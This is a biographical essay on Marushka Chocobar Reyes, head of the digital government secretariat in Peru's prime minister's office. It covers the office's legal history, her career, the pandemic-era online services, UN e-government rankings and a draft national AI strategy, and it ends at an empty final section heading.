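# Marushka Chocobar's career in Peru's digital government

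## Education and work before the Secretariat

Marushka Chocobar Reyes is a Peruvian industrial engineer who headed the digital government office of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, PCM), the office of Peru's prime minister. Before that, she worked for a bank, Microsoft, a company that certifies computer skills and several parts of the Ministry of Education. The digital government office ("the Secretariat") opened in 2017 as the Secretariat of Digital Government (SEGDI) and was later renamed the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (SGTD).

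The post matters because its holder sets rules for how the rest of the Peruvian state uses computers. The PCM's *Decreto Supremo N° 029-2021-PCM* (2021) lists the fields these rules cover: digital technologies, digital identity, interoperability (the direct exchange of data between agencies' systems), digital services, data, digital security and digital architecture. From 2020 the post's authority also extended to the private sector. In an interview for La Cámara's *La digitalización del Estado supone ahorro de S/ 9.000 millones*, Chocobar said that her office's remit covered both sectors, including electronic commerce and the digital economy.

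### How state computing reached the prime minister's office

The Spanish term for a body with this kind of power is *ente rector*, or governing body. It sets binding rules for one field of public administration and supervises how other public bodies apply them. Those bodies still do their own work, so a ministry keeps its own computing staff, who follow the governing body's standards.

The PCM is a convenient place to put such a body. It is legally a ministry, responsible for coordinating the executive branch's national and sectoral policies, as *Decreto Supremo Nº 066-2019-PCM* (2019) restated. A digital office inside the transport ministry, for example, would have to give orders to its equals, which is less of a problem for an office inside the PCM.

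Chocobar Reyes (2022), in *Política Nacional de Transformación Digital*, an article for a Peruvian law journal, traces the organization of state computing back to 1990, when the state had one national system for statistics and another for informatics. Each system was a network of offices under one governing body. The law that set out the functions of the National Institute of Statistics and Informatics (INEI) put the institute at the head of both. The members were the statistics and computing offices of ministries, state companies, regional governments, municipalities and autonomous bodies.

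For example, INEI used this power on 31 March 2003 to approve a directive on the use of e-mail that applied to public bodies across the administration (INEI, 2003).

INEI lost the job three months later, on 27 June 2003, when President Alejandro Toledo's government merged INEI's informatics division into the PCM through *Decreto Supremo Nº 066-2003-PCM* (2003). The stated reason was duplication. The PCM's public management secretariat was already responsible for drafting a national strategy for electronic government, and under the state's modernisation law, the government had to avoid giving two bodies the same work. The merger had to be completed within 45 days. The division's staff were to keep working at INEI until Congress transferred the money.

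The 2003 transfer slightly narrowed the description of the power. INEI's division had been responsible for the informatics activities "of the country", while the PCM took charge of informatics in the public administration. The older phrase probably meant little in practice, since INEI could regulate only the public sector. But the narrower wording meant that the PCM gained no authority over private companies, and the government needed a new decree in 2020 to create it.

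Chocobar Reyes writes that the INEI division became the National Office of Electronic Government and Informatics (ONGEI), the Secretariat's direct predecessor. The June 2003 decree put the work under the public management secretariat but does not contain the name ONGEI, so a later rule probably created the office under that name.

César Vilchez Inga, who ran the Secretariat's digital technologies branch, described the systems and policy in place under ONGEI in a 2018 presentation to Congress, *Primer Hackathon Parlamentario "Rumbo a la Democracia Digital"*. ONGEI had written the accreditation guides for digital signatures in 2007, and they were still in force. The state also had an interoperability platform, which lets one agency check a person's identity card, criminal record or university degree with the agency that holds the data. In 2016, ONGEI's last full year, 90 agencies used the platform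 and it handled about 1.05 million transactions. ONGEI also worked under a national policy for 2013 to 2017, whose five aims included linking the state's data, protecting information and bringing vulnerable groups online. The Secretariat inherited working systems and a strategy, so its later growth built on existing use.

### The OECD's advice and the change of 2017

Peru's wish to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich democracies, led to the push for a new office. Chocobar Reyes dates the decision to seek membership to the end of 2016, but the government had already declared its work with the OECD a matter of national interest in a 2015 decree quoted in Vilchez Inga's slides.

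On 30 November 2016 the OECD (2016) published a review of public governance in Peru, with one of its seven chapters on digital government. The OECD describes the review as an assessment of, among other things, the laws and regulations that Peru had for putting digital government into practice. Chocobar Reyes gives the four recommendations on the subject as follows:

- put digital government at the heart of public sector reform;
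- secure leadership for stronger governance, management and planning;
- digitise with a coherent and integrated approach across the whole country;
- set a course towards a public sector that runs on data.

These are broad enough to fit almost any reform, but the PCM's *Decreto Supremo Nº 033-2018-PCM* (2018), which created gob.pe, the state's single website, makes two of them more concrete. On leadership, the OECD wanted Peru to appoint a high-level leader for digital government strategy and settle who was responsible for what. On the integrated approach, it wanted services people could complete online, information ordinary users could understand, changes to the law where necessary, and real use of shared tools such as interoperability.

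In February 2017, within three months of the review, the PCM adopted new internal regulations that turned ONGEI into the Secretariat. Teaching slides from Ricardo Palma University in Lima show two branches under the Secretariat, one for digital transformation and one for digital technologies.

Chocobar Reyes writes that Peru created the Secretariat on the OECD's recommendations. The Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital (2025) still told Congress that its role as governing body resulted from alignment with the OECD. Both accounts come from the office that gained by the change. Three months is also quick for a reorganisation of the prime minister's office, which suggests that officials had begun before the review came out. The OECD's advice fits the reform closely and Peru had a strong reason to follow it, but the advice may have supported a plan that already existed.

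The reform was also more modest than the new name suggests. Under the 2017 regulations, the Secretariat proposed policies, plans and rules on "informatics" and "electronic government", the terms used before the reform, and supervised public bodies' web portals. Its authority still came from the National Informatics System of 1990. The OECD's point about leadership still applied in March 2018, more than a year after the change, when the PCM wrote that the Secretary's role needed to be strengthened so that the Secretary could lead the digital transformation.

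### Studies

Chocobar lists no jobs at INEI, ONGEI or the PCM before the Secretariat. In her 2022 article, however, she cites her own 2016 text for the advice that electronic government should put its human side ahead of its technology, which is a small sign of earlier interest in the field.

She studied industrial engineering at the University of Piura, a private university whose main campus is in northern Peru. In Peru, students who finish an undergraduate course first receive a bachelor's degree. The title of engineer is a separate qualification. Under the University Law of 2014, graduates obtain it by passing either a thesis or a "professional sufficiency" paper, which usually draws on their work experience. The title allows them to join the national engineers' association, and Peruvian law requires both the title and membership to practice as an engineer.

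Chocobar took the second route. The University of Piura holds her paper, *Modelo de gobernanza para la transformación digital del Estado* (Chocobar, 2018), dated 7 November 2018, with a note that she submitted it for the title of industrial and systems engineer. The paper is about how to govern the state's digital transformation, which was her own line of work. She had already been a manager at three companies by then, so descriptions of her as an engineer in those earlier jobs refer to her course of study and probably not to a professional title.

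It is unclear whether Chocobar completed her master's degree. The author note to her 2022 article lists a master's in systems engineering from the University of Lima. A biography on gob.pe, from a set of speaker profiles compiled in late 2022, lists only "studies" towards a master's in systems engineering and information technology at the same university. In Peru that wording usually means that someone took the courses without receiving the degree. The two texts date from within a few months of each other, so it is unlikely that she received the degree in between. The national register of degrees, kept by the university regulator SUNEDU, could settle the question. Until an entry is found there, "master's studies" is the safer description, because both texts support it.

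Chocobar has an accreditation in e-learning from an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) programme in South Korea, and a training certificate in Teaching for Understanding, a method of lesson design, from Harvard's WIDE World programme. She also has a certification as a company board member from CENTRUM Católica, a business school in Lima, and took a short course in leadership and strategic management at the Peruvian University of Applied Sciences.

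### From Interbank to the Ministry of Education

The same gob.pe biography has the fullest list of her earlier jobs, but it gives no dates. The list starts with the Secretariat and ends with the bank, so it is probably in reverse chronological order. If so, she began in business, then moved into education and later into government.

Chocobar was manager of direct marketing at Interbank, a large Peruvian bank in the Intercorp group. She then managed education for Microsoft Peru, as well as the company's schools programme, Alianza por la Educación, across the Andean region. Next she was Andean region manager for Certiport, which sells examinations and certificates in computer skills. A recent prospectus, URP's *Presentación de certificaciones internacionales*, gives examples of certificates in basic digital literacy, Microsoft Office, and Adobe and Autodesk software, and one for teachers who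 use Microsoft's products, though the range may have been different in her time.

At the Ministry of Education, Chocobar coordinated educational projects in the general directorate for educational technology. She then worked at Pronabec, the national scholarship programme, which designs, manages and evaluates scholarships and student loans for technical and university study, language courses and some specialised training (PRONABEC, 2025). Her biography lists her as director of the programme and also of the ministry's "directorate of scholarships and credits". The first title sounds like the top job, but the second could be a unit lower down or an older name for the same body. An executive directorate heads Pronabec today, and only the resolution appointing her would show whether that was her post.

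Chocobar's last listed job before the Secretariat was director of school life at the Colegio Mayor Secundario Presidente del Perú, a state boarding school. The title suggests she was responsible for the pupils' life outside lessons, though no job description confirms this.

Chocobar cannot have directed Pronabec before 2012, when Congress created it by law. The author note to her 2022 article lists the Digital Government Law, which dates from September 2018, among her achievements as Secretary. If that is right, she had left all her earlier jobs by then. The Pronabec post therefore falls between 2012 and 2018, as does the boarding school post if the list of her jobs is in chronological order. Her dates at Interbank, Microsoft, Certiport and the educational technology directorate cannot be established, nor can the length of her stay at each.

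Several of these jobs relate to her later work. At Microsoft, Certiport and the Ministry of Education's technology directorate, she worked on the use of computers in education or the certification of computer skills, and digital education and "digital talent" later fell within the Secretariat's remit. The ministry also gave her experience inside an institution that had to follow the rules of the body she would later run, because its computing office belonged to the National Informatics System. Pronabec handles applications from the public, the kind of service that gob.pe exists to put online.

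Chocobar worked at Microsoft, which sells to governments, before she set technology rules for Peru's government. Nothing in her published record shows that she favoured the company. She quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on technology and fairer growth near the start of her 2022 article, but she relies far more on the World Economic Forum and the Inter-American Development Bank.

The list includes no job running computer systems for the government as a whole, and none in cybersecurity or technology law. Her deputies covered some of these areas. Vilchez Inga ran the technology branch in 2018, and by late 2022 the subsecretary for digital policy and regulation was Fernando Veliz, a lawyer who had worked on digital signatures and data protection.

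## Appointment as Secretary and the growth of the post, 2018 to 2021

Chocobar was running the Secretariat by September 2018. On 18 September, five days after the official gazette published the Digital Government Law, the technology news site Gadgerss identified her as Secretary of Digital Government in *CA Technologies el Estado podría integrar todos sus servicios en una sola* (2018). The article covered a forum that the software company CA Technologies organised to promote a single mobile app for all state services.

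Chocobar probably took over as secretary between late March and mid-September 2018. Neither her gob.pe biography nor the author note to her 2022 article gives the date, the resolution that appointed her or the name of the person she replaced. The gazette entry would give the date and the resolution, and perhaps her predecessor's name. The author note credits her with the Digital Government Law and several later measures, but not with the March 2018 decree that created gob.pe. She would hardly have omitted the office's most visible product if she had been in charge at the time.

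She probably also came from outside the office. Her official biographies list no earlier post there, and the gob.pe biography includes a job as a project coordinator at the Ministry of Education, so it would probably have mentioned a term as subsecretary. If she did hold an earlier post in the office, it was most likely in the digital transformation branch, since Vilchez Inga ran the technology branch in 2018.

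### A post of trust

The Secretary holds what Peruvian law calls a post of trust. An official can get such a post without a public competition and lose it at any time without a stated cause. The minister in charge makes appointments and accepts resignations by ministerial resolution, according to a recital in El Peruano, the official gazette. Ministerio de Agricultura y Riego's *RS 015-2018-MINAGRI* (2018) includes a typical case from October 2018, in which the ministry accepted a livestock director's resignation and named a successor under Law 27594, which governs the executive's part in appointing officials.

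The prime minister heads the PCM, and twelve people held that office between September 2018 and early December 2022, under four presidents: Martín Vizcarra, Manuel Merino (for less than a week), Francisco Sagasti and Pedro Castillo. Any of the twelve could have replaced Chocobar with a single resolution. She was still presenting for the Secretariat in December 2022, when Congress removed Castillo and Dina Boluarte succeeded him. By October 2023, her title slide in *Estado de la Transformación Digital en América Latina* described her as an expert in the field and listed no government post.

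### The governance model in her 2018 paper

The paper Chocobar submitted for her engineer's title was about an office she already ran. She wanted to ensure that the state's existing institutions led on digital matters and issued rules that applied across ministries. She expected this to save money, speed up decisions and narrow the gaps in access to technology.

Chocobar proposed matrix teams for the day-to-day work. Members of such teams stay in their permanent departments while working on a project with colleagues from other departments. A programmer at the health ministry, for example, could stay on its payroll while helping to build a records system that several ministries would share. The teams could be vertical or transversal, depending on the need. Her model would also give ministries more power to act and involve universities, companies and civil society. She concluded that the country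 needed the model urgently and could put it in place quickly, but that its success would depend on political backing.

The Secretary needs the prime minister's backing because ministries hire and pay their own computing staff. Vizcarra's government offered that backing, at least in public. On 21 October 2019, Prime Minister Vicente Zeballos told a meeting with regional governments in Cajamarca that digital innovation was state policy, according to Andina's *Peru PM*. Less than three months later, the government issued the two urgency decrees that widened the Secretariat's authority.

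By November 2018, however, Peru had already named a national digital leader, created a matching role in every public body and passed the Digital Government Law. Central leadership was therefore formally in place for the most part, which makes the paper less of a blueprint than its date might suggest. The matrix teams it described were furthest from what existed, and later rules did little to create them.

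### Authority over public bodies

Pedro Pablo Kuczynski and Prime Minister Mercedes Aráoz signed the gob.pe decree on 22 March 2018. El Peruano (2018) published it the next day, when Vizcarra replaced Kuczynski as president. The decree put the Secretariat in charge of running the site and writing its technical rules. The Secretariat could also set deadlines for other bodies to move their pages to gob.pe and put their procedures online, prioritizing services by demand, effect on people's lives, feasibility and existing law. Any public body that built a new website or app for citizens had to follow the Secretariat's guidelines.

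Executive and autonomous constitutional bodies had until 31 July 2020 to move their websites and until the end of that year to adapt their other applications. Failure to comply was a disciplinary offence under the civil service law, and the head of each body was responsible. But the decree gave the Secretariat no power to fine or dismiss anyone. Sites that existed under a specific law could continue if they supplied their information to gob.pe.

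The same decree made the Secretariat the National Digital Government Leader, responsible for directing, evaluating and supervising the state's digital transformation. It also created a digital leader in each public body, who had to be one of the advisers to its top management. The Secretary would now deal with someone close to the head of a ministry, as well as with its computing department.

The Secretariat had 90 working days, until about early August, to define the new role. The state property agency, SBN, lists the resolution defining it under 10 December in its digest of new rules, about four months after the deadline.

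In May 2018 the PCM also ordered each public body to set up a digital government committee. The resolution, which SBN summarises, gave the Secretariat 30 days to issue guidelines for planning and managing digital government. In January 2019, public bodies had to record the evaluation of their 2018 computing plans in an application the Secretariat chose. This gave the Secretary a counterpart in each institution and some information on whether it had carried out its plans.

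Public bodies were sometimes slow to follow such rules. Vilchez Inga reported in 2018 that only 9 of 147 executive bodies had implemented Cero Papel, the state's programme for paperless administration. In 2024, a ministry still cited the 2018 rules on leaders and committees in *RM N° 00511-2024*.

The Digital Government Law gave the office a firmer legal basis. It is a legislative decree, which ranks as a law and which the government issues under powers that Congress delegates for a limited time and on set subjects. Before the law, the Secretary had depended on supreme decrees, which a later cabinet could repeal without Congress, and on the informatics system of 1990, which the recitals of the *Decreto Legislativo que aprueba la Ley de Gobierno Digital* still cite. The new law set out how national, regional and local government should manage digital identity, services, data and security.

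The state attorney's office, the Procuraduría General del Estado, for example, cited the law in its *Resolución del Procurador General del Estado N° 129-2021-PGE/PG* (2021), alongside a 2017 rule requiring the head of each body to appoint an information security officer. The Secretariat exercised its authority largely through other institutions' appointments and plans.

### The laboratory and the private sector

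At the end of 2018 the government declared digital government, innovation and the digital economy matters of national interest. The same decree created the High-Level Committee for a Digital, Innovative and Competitive Peru, according to the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo 085-2023* (2023). The committee gave senior officials a place to coordinate, which the Secretariat ranked too low to provide itself.

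In 2019 the Secretariat created the Government and Digital Transformation Laboratory by its own resolution. Public bodies could design, test and build digital services there with help from universities, companies and civil society. Chocobar Reyes writes that the office's remit had covered only the public sector until then, and that the laboratory connected it with private firms through joint projects, open innovation contests and training. The laboratory came closer to the mixed teams she had proposed than anything else that followed her 2018 paper.

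The laboratory could not compel anyone to take part. Chocobar Reyes lists two networks as its progress by 2022, one of digital innovators and one of innovation laboratories, both of which Congress strengthened through Law 31449. She does not say how many working services the laboratory produced, which would be a better measure of its progress.

The larger step came in January 2020, when the government issued two urgency decrees on digital policy. The president issues such decrees, which have the force of law, without a vote in Congress. The constitution normally limits them to urgent economic and financial matters. If the president has dissolved Congress, however, the government can legislate more widely by urgency decree until a new Congress sits, and must then submit the decrees to it. Vizcarra had dissolved Congress on 30 September 2019, and the new one did not sit until March 2020, so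 the two decrees took effect without parliamentary debate.

Urgency Decree 006-2020 created the National Digital Transformation System and made the Secretariat its governing body. Chocobar Reyes lists fourteen fields in the system, including health, justice, education, connectivity and electronic commerce, plus anything else that affects the country's digital transformation. Several of these already had a ministry in charge, and the Secretary could now claim a say in them without taking them over.

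Companies' participation in the system is mostly voluntary. They can help draft strategies, join the laboratory's work, comment on draft rules and point out regulations that hold back digital transformation. They can also open their data, within the limits of privacy and trade secrecy. Chocobar told La Cámara that her authority covered both the public and private sectors. That correctly describes its scope, but she had far more power to give orders to ministries than to companies.

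### Digital trust and the missing regulation

Urgency Decree 007-2020 created the Digital Trust Framework, which applies to digital services from public bodies and private organisations. The decree defines digital trust by how truthful, predictable, ethical, secure and reliable online interactions are, among other qualities. The framework covers data protection, ethics, transparency, digital security and consumer protection, and the Secretariat must coordinate all of them.

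Laws of this kind usually need a regulation, a supreme decree that fills in definitions and procedures. The Digital Government Law got one in February 2021 under Sagasti, and the National Digital Transformation System got one in September 2021 under Castillo. The September regulation defined digital citizenship by practical abilities such as dealing with public offices, making payments and finding information online. It also added "transformation" to the digital leaders' title.

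The Digital Trust Framework's regulation took much longer. The government approved it, as Supreme Decree 126-2025-PCM, on 4 November 2025. It took effect after a 90-day delay, in early February 2026, six years after the urgency decree and well after Chocobar had left.

Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 126-2025-PCM* (2025) gives the Secretariat the added tasks of keeping the national register of digital security incidents up to date, promoting quality seals for trustworthy services, running public campaigns and collecting data from every sector to measure digital trust. The Secretariat can also sign cooperation agreements with members of the National Digital Transformation System. The regulation provides no extra money, so the bodies involved must pay for this work from their existing budgets.

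Under the same text, the Secretariat governs digital security directly and coordinates the rest of the digital trust framework. The Ministry of Justice, through its two specialised authorities, sets and supervises the rules on data protection and transparency, and Indecopi, the competition and consumer agency, does the same for consumer protection. The article that divides up these duties names no authority for ethics, although the 2020 decree counts it among the framework's fields.

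The regulation applies to foreign companies because it defines a digital service provider as any public or private organisation responsible for a digital service in Peru, wherever the organisation is located. Firms that only supply cloud computing, hosting or similar support to such a service do not count as providers.

### What she signed and what others enacted

According to her author note, Chocobar "promoted" the Digital Government Law, the laboratory, the National Digital Transformation System and the Digital Trust Framework. The word is fair but covers very different kinds of involvement. The Secretary signs the Secretariat's own resolutions. For higher-ranking rules, the Secretariat drafts and argues for a text, and the president and ministers decide. For example, the Secretariat proposed the 2025 regulation, the PCM published a draft for comment, and the president, prime minister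 and justice minister signed it.

| Measure | Who issued it | Chocobar's probable part |
|---|---|---|
| gob.pe decree, March 2018 | Kuczynski's government | None; probably before her time |
| Digital Government Law, September 2018 | Vizcarra's government, under powers from Congress | Support at the final stage; earlier drafting uncertain |
| Rules for digital leaders, December 2018 | The Secretariat | Signed as Secretary |
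| Laboratory, 2019 | The Secretariat | Signed as Secretary |
| Urgency Decrees 006 and 007, January 2020 | Vizcarra's government | Led the office that proposed them |
| Two regulations, 2021 | Sagasti's and Castillo's governments | Led the office that drafted them |
| Digital trust regulation, November 2025 | José Jerí's government | None; after her time |

Her claim to credit is strongest for the laboratory, which needed only a resolution from her own office, and weakest for the Digital Government Law. If she arrived in mid-2018, the office may already have done much of the law's drafting.

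The Secretariat can formulate and propose a national digital transformation policy, but it cannot adopt one. The previous policy expired in 2017. Chocobar was still explaining the new one, with its six priority objectives, in her December 2022 article, and the cabinet did not approve it until July 2023.

### The proposal for a specialised agency

ComexPerú, an association of companies in foreign trade, recommended in its *Agenda Digital para el Perú 2021-2026* that the Secretariat become a specialised technical body attached to the PCM. The plan drew on interviews and workshops with specialists. A specialised technical body has its own legal personality and governing board, and creating one requires a law. Its head would be harder to remove than the Secretary, whom any new prime minister can dismiss, and digital projects often outlast Peruvian cabinets.

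There are also arguments against such an agency. The OECD had asked for high-level leadership, and the Secretary's influence over ministries comes partly from working inside the prime minister's office. An agency with a board would be more stable but further from the person whose backing Chocobar considered decisive. Her own 2018 model relied on existing institutions. The companies also had their own interests, since the same plan called for free movement of data across borders and competitive taxes.

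The plan also included a proposal to add companies and universities to the High-Level Committee, which implies that they had too few seats or none, although both were supposed to have a role under Chocobar's model. The government at least supported the idea in public when Prime Minister Violeta Bermúdez spoke about ties with companies, universities and civil society at a business conference in May 2021 (Gadgerss, *CADEdigital Perú está por encima de los promedios regionales y globales*, 2021).

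There is no known reply from Chocobar or the PCM to the agency proposal. In October 2022 slides on ComexPerú's website, Chocobar described the existing arrangement, in which the PCM exercises its authority through the Secretariat. That arrangement continued after she left the post. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (2026) still listed the Secretary among its officials on 31 March 2026, when an acting Secretary also ran the PCM's internal computing office.

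## Pandemic services, rankings and artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

### Services in the pandemic

Peru confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 6 March 2020, two months after the decrees that extended the Secretariat's authority to companies. Lockdown closed public offices, and many people dealt with the state online for the first time. Chocobar Reyes cites an Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) survey in which 28% of Peruvian respondents had done an official procedure at least partly online before the crisis, and 61% during it.

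In late 2021 Chocobar told La Cámara, the magazine of the Lima Chamber of Commerce, that the state had about 40,000 digital services. About 80% only gave guidance. On gob.pe, people could look up how to get a driving licence or a tax number, or whether they qualified for Yanapay, a pandemic cash payment.

The Secretariat offered Facilita Perú, a tool that lets agencies put forms online for simple transactions, such as making a complaint or sending a document to a public office, without building their own systems. About 600 of Peru's 1,800 municipalities used it. Complex services, such as medical records and electronic court files, need a constant exchange of data, and Chocobar said these were 30% digitised. She expected more of them to start in the first half of 2022, on a national platform that was still half finished.

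The total of 40,000 is hard to interpret. Eighty per cent of it would be 32,000 guidance services, but Chocobar said gob.pe had about 8,000 pages for them. In slides from December 2022, she counted 11,284 digital services on gob.pe. The state is unlikely to have closed most of its services in a year, so the two totals probably use different definitions. The 30% figure for complex services is more informative because people can complete those services online, although she did not say what it was a percentage of.

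Municipalities got Facilita Perú, gob.pe pages, a mapping tool and a transparency site almost free. Chocobar argued that regions could not afford their own data centres and needed only someone to manage the tools. But she also said that more than 70% of rural areas had no connection, so a municipality could publish a form on Facilita Perú that many of its residents could not open.

The office also worked with the banks' association on Paga Seguro, a programme to get food-market traders to accept payment by phone. By December 2022, 94,484 stalls had adopted digital wallets, and wallet sales in municipal markets had passed 180 million soles. That is about 1,900 soles per stall in total, so most of these traders presumably still took mainly cash.

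### The 9,000 million soles

Chocobar told La Cámara that digitisation had saved citizens 9 billion soles. Gob.pe had received about 1.8 billion visits, and she counted each one as a return trip to an office to ask a question. The estimate covers only the cost of travel. Her office had been working on the formula with a South Korean cooperation team, but she did not give its terms. Dividing the savings by the visits gives 5 soles per trip, about US$1.25 at the time, which is reasonable for a return bus fare.

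The number of trips is unreasonably high. Peru has about 33 million people, so 1,800 million visits is about 55 per inhabitant. Nearly all of them came after 6 March 2020, since by her account the site had received only 100 or 200 million before then. People would not have made an average of 50 trips each to public offices in 20 months, especially with the offices closed for part of that time. People open several pages to answer one question, come back to check on a payment, or read the instructions and then travel to the office anyway.

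The saving in fares falls to 900 million soles if one visit in ten replaced a trip, and to 180 million if one in fifty did. The whole estimate depends on this share, for which Chocobar had no published figure.

In her favour, she left out people's time, the agencies' own costs and the environmental effect. A morning away from work can cost a market trader much more than the bus fare, so each trip that gob.pe did replace probably saved more than 5 soles. She also cited an IDB finding that a digital procedure costs 95% less than one in person. The Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital's *Transformación Digital en el Perú*, slides she presented in November 2021, gives the figure as "up to" 95%. The finding concerns whole procedures, but most of what gob.pe offered was guidance.

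In the November 2021 slides, Chocobar also dated the savings to 2020 but the 1,800 million visits to 2021. A year later she reported more than 4,500 million visits and still put the savings at "more than" 9,000 million soles. At 5 soles a visit, the savings would have been 22,500 million soles. She seems to have repeated the old figure, so it does not show whether the benefit grew.

### The United Nations index

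In 2022 the United Nations ranked Peru 59th of 193 countries for digital government, up from 71st in 2020. Peru came sixth among the 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean and entered the "very high" group for the first time. Chocobar Reyes calls the ranking one of the most important in the field.

The E-Government Development Index behind it is the plain average of three scores: online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital, which covers education and people's ability to use digital technology. For Peru in 2022 the sum was:

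(0.8099 + 0.6267 + 0.8207) / 3 = 0.7524

A country needs a score above 0.75 to be in the "very high" group, according to *联合国调查*, a Chinese-language report by Shang (2026) for the news agency Xinhua. Peru exceeded that threshold by 0.0024. If it had scored 0.0073 lower in any one component, its overall score would have been exactly 0.75, and it would have missed the group.

The United Nations publishes the scores for earlier and later years too, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from.

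| Edition | Rank | Index | Online services | Telecoms | Human capital | E-participation rank (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 77 | 0.6461 | 0.8194 | 0.3913 | 0.7276 | 36 (0.8652) |
| 2020 | 71 | 0.7083 | 0.7529 | 0.5780 | 0.7940 | 55 (0.7619) |
| 2022 | 59 | 0.7524 | 0.8099 | 0.6267 | 0.8207 | 22 (0.7614) |
| 2024 | 58 | 0.8070 | 0.8377 | 0.8364 | 0.7469 | 42 (0.7534) |

Chocobar Reyes attributes the 2022 result to the development of digital services. That is fair for the two years from 2020, when online services contributed 43% of the rise, more than either of the other components. But the online services score was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2018, when she took over. About three quarters of the net gain over those four years came from telecommunications, where the transport and communications ministry and private operators do most of the work.

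These comparisons are rough because the method changes with every edition, as UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) notes. Tougher questions can lower a score even when services have improved. The same caution applies to the rises that Chocobar cited.

Peru's rank for e-participation, a measure of how governments inform and consult citizens online, changed far more than its score. Chocobar reported a climb of 32 places to 22nd in the world (33 places in the UN's current table), but Peru's score was slightly lower than in 2020. Other countries' scores must have fallen, probably because the test had changed. By 2024 Peru had fallen to 42nd, again with almost the same score. UN DESA (2024) lists measuring e-participation among the challenges of its method.

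Peru also tied for first place in the world for open data, meaning public data that anyone can download and reuse. It shared the position with ten other countries, including Estonia, Spain, Singapore and Australia, and was the only country in the Americas among them. Chocobar Reyes mentions the tie in her article, but in her December 2022 slides she listed only "1st place worldwide".

The index does not measure how many people complete a procedure online or how much time they save. The infrastructure and skills scores are national figures, so they can rise while remote districts stay offline. The UN assesses local government separately, and only in each country's most populous city. In Peru, this assessment covers Lima but not the other municipalities that Chocobar was trying to bring onto Facilita Perú.

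In 2024 Peru rose one place in the index to 58th, with a score of 0.8070. Its telecommunications score rose by 0.21, while its human capital score fell. If the telecommunications score had stayed at its 2022 level, Peru's overall score would have dropped to 0.737 and the country would have left the "very high" group.

The UN released the 2026 edition on 19 November 2026. South Korea ranked first, and the world average rose from 0.6382 to 0.6675, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). Peru is not in the top ten, and its exact rank has yet to be confirmed from the survey's country tables. The "very high" group now has 84 members, so membership is less of a distinction than in 2022, when Peru joined in 59th place. The index still weights its three components equally, according to Infobae's *Cuáles son los 10 países que tienen el mayor nivel de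 desarrollo* (2026).

Peru's results vary widely across other rankings. In her December 2022 slides, Chocobar Reyes reported that Peru ranked 14th of 198 in the World Bank's index of government technology, up from 43rd. Peru scored 0.69 in the OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index, just under the OECD average of 0.70. But *Perú solo supera a Venezuela en la región sobre adopción digital* (Azurín, 2026) reports that Peru beats only Venezuela in its region in a 2026 ranking of digital technology and AI by IMD, a Swiss business school. The World Bank and the OECD mainly assess what governments have set up, while IMD assesses how far the whole economy adopts technology.

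### Digital equity and the policy to 2030

In making the case for "digital equity", Chocobar argued that opportunities are moving online, so people without access will lose them, and that a state that digitises its services without widening access will make inequality worse. She noted that the World Economic Forum had named digital inequality as one of Peru's five main short-term risks. In her November 2021 slides, she put rural connectivity at only 14%.

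Chocobar's practical answer was to offer services that worked well on mobile phones. Most people connected through one, so such services could reach them sooner than fixed lines would. She cited IDB estimates that Peru needed about US$1 billion to close its mobile gap with OECD countries and more than US$3.8 billion to close the fixed one, with 45% of the investment going to rural areas. The Secretariat had no budget on that scale, so it could make forms usable on cheap phones but would need other bodies to extend coverage.

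She also argued, less convincingly, that digital government reduces corruption. She relied on a chart in which countries with better digital government also have a better reputation for honesty. Rich countries with strong institutions tend to do well on both, so the chart cannot show that one causes the other. She also quoted the IDB's explanation, which is at least plausible, that manual, face-to-face procedures without a standard process give officials more room to be dishonest.

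The national digital transformation policy to 2030 is a plan based on her argument. It treats the low exercise of "digital citizenship" as the problem to solve and measures progress with the national household survey, which covers eight kinds of online activity. In 2020, Peruvians did only two of the eight. This measure is more demanding than a count of services or visits, because a new web page doesn't improve it until people use the page.

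In slides from October 2022, Chocobar Reyes described the draft as having six objectives, 26 guidelines and 75 services. The objectives were connectivity, the digital economy, digital government, talent, trust and "exponential technologies", which covered AI, connected devices and virtual reality. The planned measures included a basic package of digital access, a network of digital citizenship centres, an accessibility seal and scholarships. She also warned of a "risk of going backwards" as the national emergency ended.

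The cabinet approved the policy in July 2023, at least seven months after she began presenting it to the public. The problem it addresses persists. *Advances and limitations of digital government in Peru*, a systematic review covering 2010 to 2024, finds that digital citizenship is still developing, particularly because of gaps in communications infrastructure.

### The draft AI strategy and her views on AI

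The Secretariat published a draft national AI strategy for comment in 2021, along with drafts on data governance, digital talent, and security and trust. Chocobar told La Cámara that the Secretariat had organised expert committees to design strategies in these fields and in innovation. She led the Secretariat, but there is no known record of which parts of the AI draft she wrote or changed herself.

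In the same interview she described the strategies as already applying to the whole country, which was premature. A year later, in her December 2022 article, she still described the AI strategy as "pre-published", meaning released for public comment before adoption. Her slides that month listed it as one of five planned measures under the policy's sixth objective. It was therefore still a draft when she was last known to be in office.

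The draft may still have helped Peru's reputation, although no Peruvian agency had to follow it yet. Chocobar Reyes links its publication to Peru's rise of six places in the 2021 Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, where the country ranked 91st of 160.

In her fullest statement on AI, in the 2022 article, she argues that society should think about redesigning ways of working before robotics and AI directly affect jobs. To prepare people, she wants schools, universities and adult education to encourage creativity and divergent thinking, which means coming up with many different answers to a problem. Her proposal is closer to education policy than labour policy, and she does not say which jobs are at risk, who should lead the redesign, or what should happen if automation arrives first.

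Otherwise she presents AI mainly as an opportunity that everyone should share. In slides from 2022 and 2023 she repeated a forecast that AI will add US$15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. In October 2023 Chocobar cited an industry report that put Latin America above the world average in readiness for AI and found its people optimistic about the technology. She listed high costs and a shortage of skilled people as obstacles for companies.

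Chocobar has made no known statement on how the law should regulate AI, or on dangers from AI beyond the loss of jobs. She came closest with the policy objective on "ethical use" of new technologies, a term she did not define, and a proposed regulatory sandbox for self-driving vehicles, which would let companies test them under supervision with relaxed rules. Her article also repeats the World Economic Forum's view that new technology calls for more flexible regulation. This suggests that she prefers light rules, but she was writing about technology in general.

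### Departure and later work

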